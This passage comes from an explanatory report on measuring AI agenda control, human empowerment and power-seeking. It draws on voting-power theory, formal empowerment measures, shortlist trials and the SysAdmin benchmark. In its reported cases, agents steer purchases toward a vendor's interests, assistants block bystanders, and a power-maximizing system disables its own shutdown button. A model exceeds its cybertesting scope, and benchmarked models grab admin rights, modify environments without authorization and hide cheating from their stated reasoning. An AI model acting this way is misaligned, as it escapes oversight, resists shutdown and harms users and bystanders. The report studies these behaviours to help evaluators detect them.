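Feld and colleagues also show that moving policy away from the center of opinion usually requires a very long agenda that swings between extremes, which real voters would probably notice. An AI system that knows its users well and can generate hundreds of options might come closer than a human chair to meeting the first and last conditions.

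Looking ahead does not always protect voters either. In *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature*, Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023) study a setter who makes a series of proposals to voters who anticipate what comes next. She gets her favorite outcome whatever the original policy was, under a condition that holds when there are several issues or a sum of money to divide. The result does not apply to the five directors, who would still refuse to go above 8 however many offers the agent made.

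### Expressing agenda control as a number

The simplest measure is how much the outcome changes when the agent loses control of the options. For the five directors and a current budget of $2 million, the outcome falls from $8 million to $5 million, a change of $3 million. For a choice between suppliers, the measure is the share of decisions that would change.

The shift measures the power the agent uses. If the agent happened to want 5, it would offer 5 and the shift would be zero, even though the agent could have obtained anything from 2 to 8. An evaluator should therefore also report the width of that range, which is 6.

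*Strategic Power Revisited* (Napel and Widgrén, 2002) instead measures power by sensitivity, which is how far the outcome would move relative to a small change in what a player wants. With a current budget of 2, the agent that wants 10 gets 8, and it would still get 8 if it wanted 10.1, so its power at that point is 0. If the middle director wanted 5.1 instead of 5, the agent could raise its offer by 0.2, twice the change in what she wanted, so her power is 2. If the agent wanted only 6, it would get 6, and a small change in what it wanted would move the budget by the same amount, so its power would be 1.

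Because the answer depends so heavily on the situation, Napel and Widgrén average it over many possible preferences. In their example, a proposer needs four of five votes, the current policy is 0, and everyone's preferred policy is a random number between 0 and 1. The steps are:

1. The proposer needs the voter with the second-lowest preference. It gets exactly what it wants unless that voter's preference is less than half its own, which happens 37.5 percent of the time.
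2. The proposer's power is 1 in the remaining cases, so its average is 0.625.
3. In the 37.5 percent of cases where the voter limits the offer, that voter's power is 2. Each of the five is equally likely to be that voter, so each has an average of 2 × 0.375 / 5, or 0.15.

If three votes were enough, the same calculation would give the proposer 0.84 and each voter 0.06. The Penrose–Banzhaf measure would be 0 for the proposer in both cases, because the proposer has no vote.

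Napel and Widgrén designed this measure partly to avoid confusing power with luck. An earlier index scored players by how close results came to what they wanted. Napel and Widgrén imagine a boy who proposes what his friends do each afternoon, which the friends then vote on. His little brother has similar tastes but no say. On the earlier index, the little brother would score higher than the friends who vote. An AI assistant that wanted what its users want would get a high score for the same reason.

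### Whether preferences belong in a measure of power

Braham and Holler (2005), in *The Impossibility of a Preference-Based Power Index*, reject any index that depends on what the players want. They define power as a general ability to affect outcomes, which comes only from the rules and the actions they allow. They compare power to solubility, which salt has even if nobody ever puts it in water.

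Napel and Widgrén (2005), in *The Possibility of a Preference-Based Power Index*, reply that what one player can bring about depends on how the others will respond, which depends on what those players want. They also argue that there is no sharp line between inability and unwillingness. Braham and Holler would take account of a phobia that stops someone from using an elevator, but not of a strong preference for the stairs, although the two can differ only in degree.

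In the example of the five directors, Napel and Widgrén are right that the rules are not enough. The rules allow the agent to propose any figure and the directors to reject it, so we need to know the directors' preferences to work out that the agent can get 8 but not 9. However, the range from 2 to 8 does not depend on what the *agent* wants. This makes the range especially useful for AI systems, whose goals may be unknown or may change with the next round of training. Napel and Widgrén would not leave out the agent's preferences entirely, because other people may react to them. For example, directors who learned that the agent wanted $10 million might stop trusting its forecasts.

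### A trial for an AI system that writes shortlists

Suppose the furniture maker's purchasing agent receives twelve offers for each purchase and shows a manager only three. An evaluator could test its influence like this:

1. For 400 purchases, let chance decide whether the manager sees the agent's shortlist or all twelve offers in random order.
2. Have the agent write a shortlist for every purchase, including those where the manager sees the full list.
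3. For the full-list purchases, count how often the manager picks an offer that the agent would have left out.
4. Compare the suppliers chosen in the two groups, to find out whether the agent also influences choices in other ways, such as by the order of its three offers.

If managers who see the full list pick an offer the shortlist omitted in 50 of 200 purchases, they could not have made those 50 choices from the shortlist. The shortlist would therefore have changed at least 25 percent of the decisions, with a margin of error of about 6 points. This count avoids Dahl's problem of the chameleon, because correctly guessing what managers want reduces it.

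The result also depends on what would replace the agent. If a list of the three cheapest offers would have left out the manager's choice 40 percent of the time, replacing the agent with that rule would restrict managers more. The evaluator should also check which offers the agent omits. Suppose 40 of the 50 omitted choices came from suppliers that don't use the AI vendor's payment system, although such suppliers made only half of the offers. The agent, or its vendor, may be steering business to suppliers that do use it.

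*Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) lists several ways to randomize such trials. In a parallel trial, each person stays in one group throughout, while in an interleaved trial, each task is randomized separately, as in the example above. Interleaving needs fewer managers, but a manager who discovers a good supplier on a full list may ask for it the next time the agent leaves it out. This would make the agent look less influential than it is in normal use.

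A short trial will also miss anticipated reactions. Suppliers that never make the shortlist may stop bidding, and showing managers the full list for a month will not bring them back. To test for this, the firm could announce that managers will see every offer for some randomly chosen products over the next year, and then count the bids.

### Experiments on defaults, rankings and shortlists

Experiments from 2025 and 2026 suggest that an AI system's influence depends greatly on how it presents the options. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 people to choose an e-book. The researchers randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored, so about 20 percent of people would have picked a sponsored book by chance.

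| How the system promoted sponsored books | Share choosing one |
|---|---|
| Near the top of ordinary search results | 22.4% |
| First among a chatbot's recommendations | 26.8% |
| The chatbot also tried to persuade | 61.2% |
| Persuasion with a warning and a "Sponsored" label | 55.5% |
| Persuasion that the chatbot tried to hide | 40.7% |

Persuasion had a large effect on people's choices, while order alone had little. Only 22 percent of people in the ordinary persuasion group reported noticing any bias, so asking users whether an AI system steers them is a poor test. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share of people who kept their book instead of taking $1 fell by about 5 percentage points in each persuasion group, but most of those who had chosen to keep their book still did.

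Defaults can matter more than order. In an experiment in *Emulating Aggregate Human Choice Behavior and Biases with GPT Conversational Agents* (2026), a chatbot described one option as the status quo. This raised the share choosing a particular budget split from 14 to 51 percent and the share choosing a particular college job from 53 to 70 percent, but had no significant effect on a choice between investments.

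An AI system can also remove options altogether, and people may do better as a result. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025), 1,600 people played a game about fighting wildfires. An AI agent scored the possible moves, and players could choose only from those that scored close enough to the best one. A setting controlled how close, ranging from 0, which left players essentially no choice, to 1, which allowed any move. With a well-chosen setting, players did about 30 percent better than people playing without help, and slightly better than the AI agent playing alone. A company that looked only at performance would therefore have a good reason to let the AI restrict people's choices, so evaluations need to score performance and control separately.

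Research on hiring shows that a shortlist can be skewed without anyone intending it. Xu (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, simulated hiring for 24 occupations. Applicants who wrote their resumes with the same language model that screened them were 23 to 60 percent more likely to make the shortlist than equally qualified applicants who wrote their own. People may not correct this bias later. *BiasLab* (2026) cites an experiment in which people who saw recommendations from a racially biased AI chose the candidates it favored up to 90 percent of the time, while people without AI help chose candidates from each group at equal rates.

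### When there is no full list

Predicting the effect of agenda control from theory is difficult. Rosenthal (1990) notes in *The Setter Model* that the prediction requires knowing the rules, what the agenda setter and the voters want, whether voters look ahead, and what everyone knows. A shortlist trial needs much less information and is practical wherever an organization keeps the full list of options and often makes the same kind of decision, as in purchasing or hiring.

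Such trials can detect part of a gradual loss of human influence that voting indices miss, because people may keep every vote while AI systems choose more and more of the options. Moon and Boudreaux call this AI agenda control. If evaluators pool their results, a trial could also help detect a vendor or small group that uses shortlists to steer thousands of organizations. It would reveal little about an AI system that seizes resources without asking anyone.

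A simple count of changed decisions, like a measure in bits, gives no extra weight to important ones. Leaving "shut down the agent" off a list of responses to a security breach would add only one to the count, so evaluators should test the most important decisions separately.

Some decisions are rare and open-ended, so there is no full list of options to compare with the AI's. If a government asks an AI system how to respond to a crisis, nobody knows which good ideas it failed to mention. The evaluator could ask independent teams to draft their own options for practice crises, and record how often officials choose one that the AI left out. That rate is only a minimum, since the teams may have missed some of the same options as the AI, especially if they used the same system.

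## Measuring the power people keep

Resource lists, influence trials and voting indices all start from an AI system or a particular decision. An evaluator can instead start from people and ask what they could still achieve if they tried. This is the most direct approach, because human disempowerment is the harm people fear, and an AI system gaining power is only one possible cause of it.

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define control as the ability to set plausible goals and reliably achieve them. On this definition, people can lose control without any AI system gaining it, because disruption alone may be enough. Suppose every timber company starts screening orders with AI, and the software wrongly rejects most small customers. A small furniture maker can no longer buy timber, but no AI system has gained control or tried to, so a test for power-seeking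 would not detect this loss.

### From goals to bits

Jobst Heitzig, of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, and the independent researcher Ram Potham published the most developed measure of this kind in 2025 and revised their paper in August 2026 as *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*. They mean the measure mainly as an objective for AI systems to pursue, but an evaluator can use the same formulas to score a situation.

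The calculation starts with a list of goals a person might have. A goal is a set of states of the world, such as all those in which the firm has a contract with supplier 1. The person's capability *C* for a goal is 1 if the goal already holds. Otherwise it is the average capability at the next step times γ, the discount rate. Capability is therefore the probability that the person would reach the goal if they pursued it, discounted for delay. If the person is sure to reach a goal in three steps, their capability for it is γ³, or 0.73 if γ is 0.9.

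The person's power *I*, in bits, combines the capabilities for all the goals:

*I* = log₂ [sum over all goals of *C*^ζ]

The exponent ζ (zeta) determines how much reliability matters, and Heitzig and Potham recommend setting it to 2. The table applies the formula to a purchasing manager, ignoring delay:

| What the manager could get | Sum of squares | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Any of four suppliers, for certain | 4 × 1 = 4 | 2 bits |
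| Either of two suppliers, for certain | 2 × 1 = 2 | 1 bit |
| Any of four suppliers, with probability 1/2 | 4 × 1/4 = 1 | 0 bits |
| Supplier 1, whatever she does | 1 + 0 + 0 + 0 = 1 | 0 bits |
| A supplier drawn at random from four, whatever she does | 4 × 1/16 = 1/4 | −2 bits |

The third row describes a manager who can choose between two coin tosses, one between suppliers 1 and 2 and the other between suppliers 3 and 4. With an exponent of 1, she would score 1 bit, the same as a manager who can choose either of two suppliers for certain. Heitzig and Potham think the second manager has more power, so they require an exponent above 1. They choose 2 because it makes the scale symmetrical, so that full control over four outcomes gives 2 bits and pure chance over the same four gives −2.

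The choice has an odd consequence. The manager with the coin tosses scores 0 bits, as does the manager who gets supplier 1 whatever she does, although the first can double her chance of getting the supplier she wants and the second can change nothing. (The 2026 version also requires that the present state always satisfy some goal on the list, which keeps scores from falling below zero. Heitzig and Potham drop that requirement when they explain the exponent, and the table does too.)

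### The axioms

In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, the 2025 version, Heitzig and Potham called their use of a logarithm somewhat arbitrary. The revision derives it from axioms. The main ones for an individual's power are:

- *Neutrality*: only the capabilities matter, not which goals they belong to.
- *Unreachable goals*: adding a goal that the person cannot reach changes nothing.
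- *Reliability*: moving capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one increases power.
- *Delay*: if the same delay affects every goal, it does not change which of two situations gives more power.
- *Additivity*: power over unrelated matters adds up. A manager with four sure choices of supplier and two sure choices of vacation week has 2 + 1 = 3 bits.

Together with some technical conditions, these determine the formula above, except for the choice of unit and exponent. The axioms for capability allow many formulas, and Heitzig and Potham say they picked the simplest.

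Neutrality is the most debatable axiom. It keeps the evaluator from deciding which goals are worthy, but it also means the measure, like the others in bits, gives important goals no extra weight.

Unlike empowerment, this measure accounts for human error, so extra options can reduce a person's power. Suppose a tired manager is 7.4 times as likely to pick the option she wants as any one of the others. Her power is 0.63 bits with two options, 1.09 with six and −1.05 with a hundred. Her empowerment would keep rising, to 6.6 bits with a hundred options, because it depends on what her actions could do, regardless of whether she picks the right one.

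### Adding up people

To combine people's power, Heitzig and Potham require that everyone count equally and that moving power from a stronger person to a weaker one raise the total. They also require that adding an all-powerful person leave the total unchanged, so that it reflects how the least powerful are doing. The resulting formula is:

*P* = −log₂ [sum over all people of 2^(−ξ*I*)]

Here ξ (xi) sets the aversion to inequality. With ξ = 1, two people who have 4 bits between them get these totals:

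| First person | Second person | Aggregate power |
|---|---|---|
| 2 bits | 2 bits | 1.00 |
| 3 bits | 1 bit | 0.68 |
| 4 bits | 0 bits | −0.09 |

This makes the measure useful for detecting a small group that gains power over everyone else, since the group's gains add almost nothing to the total and everyone else's losses reduce it. Gains offset losses more easily among people with many options. If one person loses one of 100 sure options, giving two more to someone else with 100, or five more to someone with 200, offsets the loss.

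Heitzig and Potham also want to protect a person's last real choice. With ξ = 1, if two people have 1 bit each and one of them drops to 0, no gain for the other can make up for it. But this protection doesn't extend to larger groups. If three people start with 1 bit each, one drops to 0 and the other two rise to 3 bits, the total goes up from −0.58 to −0.32. Protecting one person's last bit against any gains by *k* others requires ξ to be at least log₂(*k* + 1), which is about 20 for a million people.

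The total also falls whenever the evaluator adds someone to the list, unless that person is all-powerful. Removing people raises it, so an evaluator who dropped the dead from the list would score a death as an improvement. Evaluators should therefore keep the list fixed when comparing two situations. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that questions about population and who counts as human would arise in large applications.

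A further formula combines the totals over time and across uncertain futures, again with extra weight on bad periods and bad outcomes.

### How influence, revealed goals and attained goals are related

Empowerment, the most information a person's actions could carry into the future, needs no list of goals, so it would be convenient if it could stand in for the ability to attain them. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, show that it cannot. They connect the two through a third quantity, *goal revelation*, which is how many bits an observer who sees what happens could learn about the goal the person was pursuing. In a paper dated November 4, 2026, they prove that:

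floor from attainment ≤ goal revelation ≤ information from the person's actual actions ≤ empowerment

Each step has a simple reason:

1. If people usually get what they pursue, an observer can guess the goal from the result. A standard theorem, Fano's inequality, turns the rate of correct guesses into a minimum number of bits. This floor rises with the person's power.
2. A goal can affect the world only through what the person does, so events cannot reveal more about the goal than the person's actions carry into them.
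3. Empowerment is the maximum over all possible ways of acting, and the person's actual way of acting is one of them.

The first step assumes that the goals are equally likely and that no course of events satisfies more than one of them. Two counterexamples show that the chain does not guarantee anything in the other direction.

In the first, a person has three steps and one of four goals, and an AI assistant decides which controls work. The assistant can connect the person to a board of seven switches unrelated to any of the goals. At each step the person can flip one switch or do nothing, which gives 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible histories, or 9 bits of empowerment. The assistant can instead make the controls for the four goals work. The person can then reach any one of the four goals at any of the three steps, or none at all, which gives 13 histories, or about 3.7 bits.

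| Assistant's choice | Empowerment | Goal revelation | Chance of attaining the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switchboard | 9 bits | 0 bits | 0 |
| Working controls | 3.7 bits | 2 bits | 1 |

An assistant that tried to maximize the person's empowerment would therefore choose the useless switchboard, and adding switches or time would widen the gap.

The second counterexample is a scrambled interface. Suppose a manager wants either supplier A or supplier B, and the ordering system gives her the one she asks for 90 percent of the time and an error message otherwise. Goal revelation is 0.9 bits. If somebody then swaps the two options, so that asking for A gets her B and asking for B gets her A, she never gets what she wants. The floor from attainment falls from 0.53 bits to 0, but goal revelation stays at 0.9 bits because an observer who knows about the swap can still infer her goal equally well.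 The example assumes that she keeps making the same requests, though a real manager would soon notice the swap and ask for the opposite. It applies better to systems whose results people see too late to adjust.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also checked how often the measures disagree in environments that weren't designed to separate them. They generated 1,000 random environments, each with 50 possible states, eight actions and five outcomes, all of which counted as goals. Empowerment and goal revelation ranked the same state highest in 57.8 percent of the environments, and goal revelation and the floor did so in 41.8 percent. Picking at random would give 2 percent, so the measures are clearly related. The state with the highest floor was, on average, at the 96th percentile on goal revelation. But the setup favored agreement because it contained no useless switches or swapped wires, and agreement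 fell as the numbers of actions and outcomes grew.

### A floor that evaluators can compute from logs

The floor from attainment depends on what people would achieve if they had goals they may not actually have, which no log records. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues therefore derive a second floor on goal revelation from two figures that logs can supply: *p*, the share of sessions in which users attain the goal they are pursuing, and *q*, the share of all listed goals that an average session satisfies, whether the user wanted them or not. Goal revelation is then at least

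*p* log₂(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) log₂[(1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*)]

Suppose the furniture maker's list has 20 goals, and an average session with its purchasing agent satisfies two of them, so *q* is 0.1.

| Users who attain their goal (*p*) | Goals satisfied anyway (*q*) | Floor |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 1.97 bits |
| 60% | 10% | 1.08 bits |
| 80% | 50% | 0.28 bits |
| 10% | 10% | 0 bits |
| 0% | 10% | 0.15 bits |

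The third row shows why the correction for chance is useful. An 80 percent success rate means little if half the goals on the list would come true whatever the user wanted. In the last row, a system that always thwarts its users still scores above zero, because consistent failure also reveals what they wanted. The evaluator must therefore check that *p* is higher than *q*.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues propose the floor as a way to monitor gradual disempowerment in deployed systems, but warn against training a system on it because that would corrupt the measurement. The floor can also mislead when changes are slow, because its formula assumes that all goals are equally likely, while real users choose which goals to bring. If managers stop asking for suppliers that the agent never finds, their success rate rises even as their real options shrink. An evaluator could avoid this by occasionally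 asking managers to pursue a goal drawn at random from the list.

### When an assistant disempowers a bystander

A log of users' sessions also leaves out everyone who isn't a user. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem in a simulated five-by-five grid with walls and movable boxes. A user and a bystander each walk toward a goal square, and when they reach it, a new goal appears elsewhere. An AI assistant trained only to help the user can move boxes that block the way.

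They measured the bystander's effective empowerment over the next three steps. EELMA estimates the same quantity for language models. The assistant disempowers the bystander if the bystander's effective empowerment is lower than it would be with an assistant that acts at random. They tested four kinds of assistant on 100 random layouts each. The training objective was either to maximize the user's effective empowerment or to infer the user's goal and help with it.

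| What the assistant can do | Disempowers bystander: trained on user's empowerment | Disempowers bystander: trained on user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Greater ability did not always make things worse. Once the assistant could freeze the bystander for three steps, the training objective made the largest difference. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-based assistant treats the bystander's movements as interference and learns to stop them. The other assistant's objective assumes that the bystander moves at random, so that assistant gains little from freezing the bystander.

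The assistants also disempowered bystanders in less obvious ways. Some stayed on the bystander's goal square. In one layout, the bystander starts in a corner behind a box, and the assistant leaves the box there because the user never needs that corner. The bystander loses nothing compared with having no assistant, but this still counts as disempowerment because the baseline is an assistant that moves boxes at random, which sometimes frees the bystander by accident.

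Yang and colleagues then trained an assistant to maximize the sum of both people's empowerment. In 52 percent of the 106 layouts where the ordinary empowerment-based assistant had disempowered the bystander, the new one increased the bystander's empowerment, and it made no significant difference in the rest. But the user reached significantly fewer goals.

The percentages are not estimates for real offices, and the bystander in these experiments never adapts or complains. But the problem is easy to recognize in Yang and colleagues' example of a manager's scheduling assistant that keeps reserving the scarce meeting rooms. The manager would rate the assistant highly, and only a measure that included her colleagues would show their loss.

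### Who chooses the list of goals

A person's measured power depends heavily on which goals are on the list. Suppose the furniture maker's list begins with four suppliers, all attainable, so a manager has 2 bits of power. A year later, she can get only one of the four, but the developer has added twelve colors of cardboard box, all attainable. The sum is now 13, and her measured power has risen to 3.7 bits. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that some goals come in many more variations than others and that this invites manipulation. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues add that an AI system that maximizes the measure could game the choice of list.

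Heitzig and Potham suggest, as one remedy, dropping the separate list of goals and counting every possible state of the world as a goal. The score then depends, as with Turner's formula, on how finely the model of the world divides it into states, so the choice of goals moves to whoever builds the model.

Oberman avoids the list by using only what the person wanted at the start. In his simplest example, a person who follows an adviser's suggestions 30 percent of the time has lost 30 percent of what they could guarantee for themselves. His index measures this loss separately from the damage already done to the person's situation, which a later limit on the adviser's influence would not undo. A drawback of using a person's original wants is that people sometimes change their minds for good reasons.

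Using a long list of possible goals helps to detect a loss of power when an AI has changed what a person wants. If an AI adviser persuades a manager that she never wanted suppliers 2, 3 and 4, and they then become unavailable, a measure based on her present wants shows no loss, while Heitzig and Potham's measure falls from 2 bits to 0. Their measure therefore avoids part of Lukes's problem of people who consent because someone has shaped their desires. However, Chin and colleagues define control to include setting goals as well as achieving them, and the measure covers only achieving them, so a person who can no longer think of anything to want could keep a high score.

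No formula can settle which goals belong on the list. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that any assessment of human influence involves judgments about which forms of influence matter and whose interests count. The people affected should therefore choose the goals before the evaluation begins, and the developer should not be able to change them afterward. Publishing the capability for each goal alongside the total also helps, because the total alone could hide the loss of three suppliers if people gained a choice of twelve box colors.

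### Who models the people

Measured capability also depends on a model of how people would act if they had each goal. If the model assumes that a manager would get any of four suppliers 90 percent of the time, her measured capability is 1.7 bits. If she would actually succeed only half the time, it should be 0. Heitzig and Potham warn that an AI system could end up with a convenient but inaccurate model and engage in "wishful thinking" about how capable people are.

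An evaluator can replace the model with a trial by giving people randomly chosen goals and counting how often they succeed. Each goal needs several attempts, because with only one the measured success rate is always 0 or 1 and squaring it changes nothing. Four goals that each have a 50 percent chance of success would then appear to give about 1 bit of power instead of 0. With ten attempts per goal, the estimate falls to about 0.14 bits.

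The trial should also vary what the AI system does, because people's power may depend on its help. A manager who has let her purchasing skills lapse might get these results for four suppliers:

| The AI agent | Success rate for each supplier | Manager's power |
|---|---|---|
| Helps as usual | 100% | 2.0 bits |
| Is switched off | 60% | 0.5 bits |
| Works against her | 20% | −2.6 bits |

Heitzig and Potham's formula gives only the first row for a helpful AI agent, because it uses the agent's expected behavior. The last row is closer to Oberman's idea of what a person can guarantee whatever the adviser says, and is the most relevant to a takeover. Chat ratings such as those in *Who's in Charge?* cannot supply the last two rows, because they cover only conversations in which the assistant took part.

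Heitzig and Potham show what can go wrong if an AI system considers only the first row. In most cases, a system that maximizes human power and controls its own pause and destroy buttons would keep the pause button working but disable the destroy button, because destroying the system would permanently reduce the power of people who rely on its help. In one simulation, people have 100 bits of power with the system's help and 90 without it. The system then keeps the pause button working only if it expects people to press it less than about one time in eleven. An evaluator who used the same long-term score would have to count the loss of the destroy button as an improvement. Heitzig and Potham suggest that the system could assume a small chance that it will break down or turn hostile, which should discourage it from making people dependent.

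They also note that an AI system might increase people's power but increase its own even more, for instance by making discoveries that only it can understand. Measuring human power alone would miss this, so evaluators still need to measure the AI system's power separately.

### From a grid to a society

A computer can calculate Heitzig and Potham's measure exactly in a small simulated world by working backward from the final states. Larger worlds require machine learning, and in their 2025 paper Heitzig and Potham were unsure whether the second stage of their method would always converge on an answer. The paper's only experiment used a small grid with one person behind a locked door. In all five runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, open the door and step aside, although it had no information about where the person wanted to go.

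An evaluator could run a trial with assigned goals within a company and repeat it every year, but nobody can assign the people of a whole country goals such as changing the government. The measure would also miss much of what Kulveit and colleagues fear, because it scores people one at a time. A worker has almost no chance of winning a strike alone, whether or not AI can do the work, so automation would barely change that worker's score. The loss would appear only in what workers can achieve together. Heitzig and Potham mention that one could define power the same way for groups, using goals they pursue jointly, but do not develop the idea. RAND's decisive coalitions also cover groups, but only for decisions with known rules.

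## Testing whether an agent seeks power

A measure of power describes an agent's position. To test whether the agent *seeks* power, an evaluator gives it a task, lets it act, and compares the power it ends up with to a baseline, the level of power or access from which gains are measured. The comparison could in principle use any of the measures above, but most tests count permissions and other resources because these appear in logs.

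### Three baselines for one job

Suppose the furniture maker starts giving its maintenance agent access one job at a time. The job is to move the firm's order records from an old server to a new one, which requires altering only those two systems. The agent's instructions allow it to alter five: both servers, the backups, the network settings and the mail system. Payroll is off limits, but nobody has locked it. The table shows three trial runs and counts the systems outside each baseline.

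| The agent gained access to | Beyond doing nothing | Beyond the least access that suffices | Beyond what the firm allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both servers | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| All five allowed systems | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Both servers and payroll | 3 | 1 | 1 |

Taking all five allowed systems is the worst result under the least-access baseline, but only the payroll run breaks the firm's own rules. The evaluator has to compare lists of systems here, because subtracting the five allowed systems from the three taken in the payroll run would give −2 and hide the breach.

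Doing nothing is a poor baseline for this purpose because measuring against it shows two gains even when the agent does exactly what it should. The baseline works better for detecting attempts to *keep* power. If the agent's access to the backups expires on Friday and the agent renews it, the agent has no more access than before, but more than if it had done nothing.

The least-access baseline is the closest to what people usually mean by power-seeking, but using it requires knowing the least access a task needs. This is easy to work out for moving records between two servers, but nobody knows it for a job like "help this company grow over the next five years".

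The third baseline depends on how carefully the principal wrote the rules. If the firm had allowed all twenty of its systems, every run would score zero. Evaluators also need to distinguish what the principal allowed from what the equipment made possible. In 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access deliberately switched on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organizations. UK AISI reviewed 122 runs and found 19 out-of-scope actions in 10 of them, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35 runs. A baseline taken from the network settings would have treated the internet access as permitted.

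### Gains taken and gains granted

People can also give an agent more power. Suppose the maintenance agent ends a job with access to payroll. It may have logged in with a password it found, asked a manager for access and wrongly said that the job required it, or accepted access that the manager offered to save time later. The score rises by one system in each case. All three gains exceed what the job needed, but if the manager had the authority to change the rules, only the login with the found password exceeds what the firm allowed.

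Evaluators should therefore record how the agent gained power in each case, and include trials where someone offers it access it does not need. Power that people grant the agent matters most for gradual disempowerment, in which people voluntarily hand over decisions. A test that checks only for broken rules would miss an agent that encourages them to do so.

### Ability and inclination

An agent can score low because it is not inclined to seek power or because it is unable to. To help distinguish these, evaluators can run the test once with ordinary instructions and once with instructions to gain as much access as possible. Suppose two agents each take unneeded access in 2 of 100 ordinary runs, but when instructed to take it, one succeeds in 80 of 100 runs and the other in 3. The more capable agent evidently refrains most of the time. The other agent's low score is much less reassuring, because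 its successor might have the same inclination and more skill.

Carlsmith distinguishes an AI system's motivations from its options. Better options can make seeking power worthwhile even if the system's motivations have not changed. A system also needs time to gain power and then use it, so short tests will tend to find little power-seeking.

Developers' risk assessments depend on the same distinction. In its April 2026 risk update on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic called the model its best aligned so far on essentially every dimension it could measure. It also thought the model probably posed a greater alignment-related risk than any it had released before, because the model was more capable.

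### The SysAdmin benchmark

Azarm and colleagues' SysAdmin benchmark, from July 2026, uses the least-access baseline. Each model works through ten system administration tasks in one continuous conversation, with up to 25 turns per task. At every turn it gives a command and a short explanation of its thinking. Azarm and colleagues chose tasks that a model could complete without extra power but where extra power might seem useful. In one, the model has to create an account that can only read certain logs. Also giving itself unlimited administrator rights counts as power-seeking.

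The benchmark has five categories: self-preservation, increasing autonomy, acquiring resources, modifying the environment without authorization, and concealment. Its four conditions combine two additions to the instructions, a warning that the model will be terminated if it passes fewer than 70 percent of its tests and a notice that reviewers will look for shortcuts. Seven models each completed ten runs of ten tasks in every condition, for a total of 2,800 tasks.

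An AI judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, read the logs and flagged 51 tasks. Two human annotators then reviewed them and confirmed 40. The rates by condition correspond to 14 flagged tasks with neither a termination warning nor a review notice, 7 with only the warning, 15 with only the notice and 15 with both. The warning evidently did not make power-seeking more common, and with so few cases the drop to 7 may be due to chance.

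To correct for the judge's mistakes, Azarm and colleagues use this formula:

corrected rate = (*p* + *q*₀ − 1) / (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1)

- *p* is the share of tasks that the judge flagged: 51/2,800, or 0.0182.
- *q*₀ is the share of harmless tasks that the judge correctly left unflagged: 2,749/2,760, or 0.996.
- *q*₁ is the share of power-seeking tasks that the judge caught: 40/40, or 1.

The result for all models together is 1.43 percent, which is simply 40 out of 2,800. The published rates for each model imply the counts in the middle column:

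| Model | Tasks flagged, of 400 | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24 | 5.56% |
| GPT-5.2 | 8 | 1.54% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6 | 1.03% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 0.78% |
| Grok 4 | 5 | 0.78% |
| GPT-5-mini | 3 | 0.28% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0 | 0.00% |

Environment modification was the most common category, with an average score of 2.38 percent. This is higher than the uncorrected overall rate of 1.82 percent, which would be impossible if both figures counted the same tasks in the same way. The benchmark has separate judges for each category and a combined judge, so the two figures probably come from different judges.

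Grok 4 Fast's power-seeking rate of zero is weak evidence about its inclinations, because it typically gave up on hard tasks after four or five turns and completed at most 43 percent of its tasks. Across all models, the rate was 8.7 percent for tasks that took 16 to 20 turns and 1.0 percent for those that took five or fewer. An easier set of tasks would probably have lowered every model's rate.

Newer models have superseded all seven. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, according to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026). The evaluation group METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 to be a substantial step above Fable 5.1, which is much newer than Opus 4.6. SysAdmin's rates may therefore not hold for current models.

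### Tasks the judge did not flag

The corrected rates assume that the judge missed nothing. The annotators began with 51 randomly chosen unflagged tasks and found no power-seeking in them. They checked more, again found none, and assumed the same of all 2,749.

If people check *n* random unflagged tasks and find no power-seeking, the 95 percent upper limit on its true share among unflagged tasks is about 3/*n*. After 51 such checks, up to about 160 unflagged tasks could still have involved power-seeking, which would raise the overall rate from 1.4 to about 7 percent. After 300 checks, those limits would fall to 27 tasks and 2.4 percent. For rare behavior, a modest number of extra human checks can therefore reduce uncertainty more than running thousands more tasks.

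Azarm and colleagues tested whether the judge could recognize power-seeking by explicitly telling Gemini 2.5 Pro to acquire privileges, expand its work beyond the assigned tasks and persist when told to stop. The judge flagged all 40 of these runs, but this shows only that it catches blatant cases. The researchers had also adjusted the judge's instructions because it flagged too much, so it no longer counted unneeded use of administrator rights where this is standard practice. They suggest that counting such cases would give an upper bound.

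The judge also relied partly on the models' stated thoughts to tell mistakes from deliberate acts. In separate tests for cheating, UK AISI found that models often did not mention the cheating in their written reasoning and did not reliably admit it when asked. So a model's silence about its motives is weak evidence that they were harmless.

### Flagged acts that were confusion

Some of the flagged acts look more like confusion than power-seeking. Each model could see the names of all ten tasks from the start. Gemini 2.5 Pro often finished one task and then started another before it was assigned, guessing from the name what the task involved. In one case, it completed a log summary and then installed software for a data-processing project it had made up. The judge gave this the highest possible score for environment modification.

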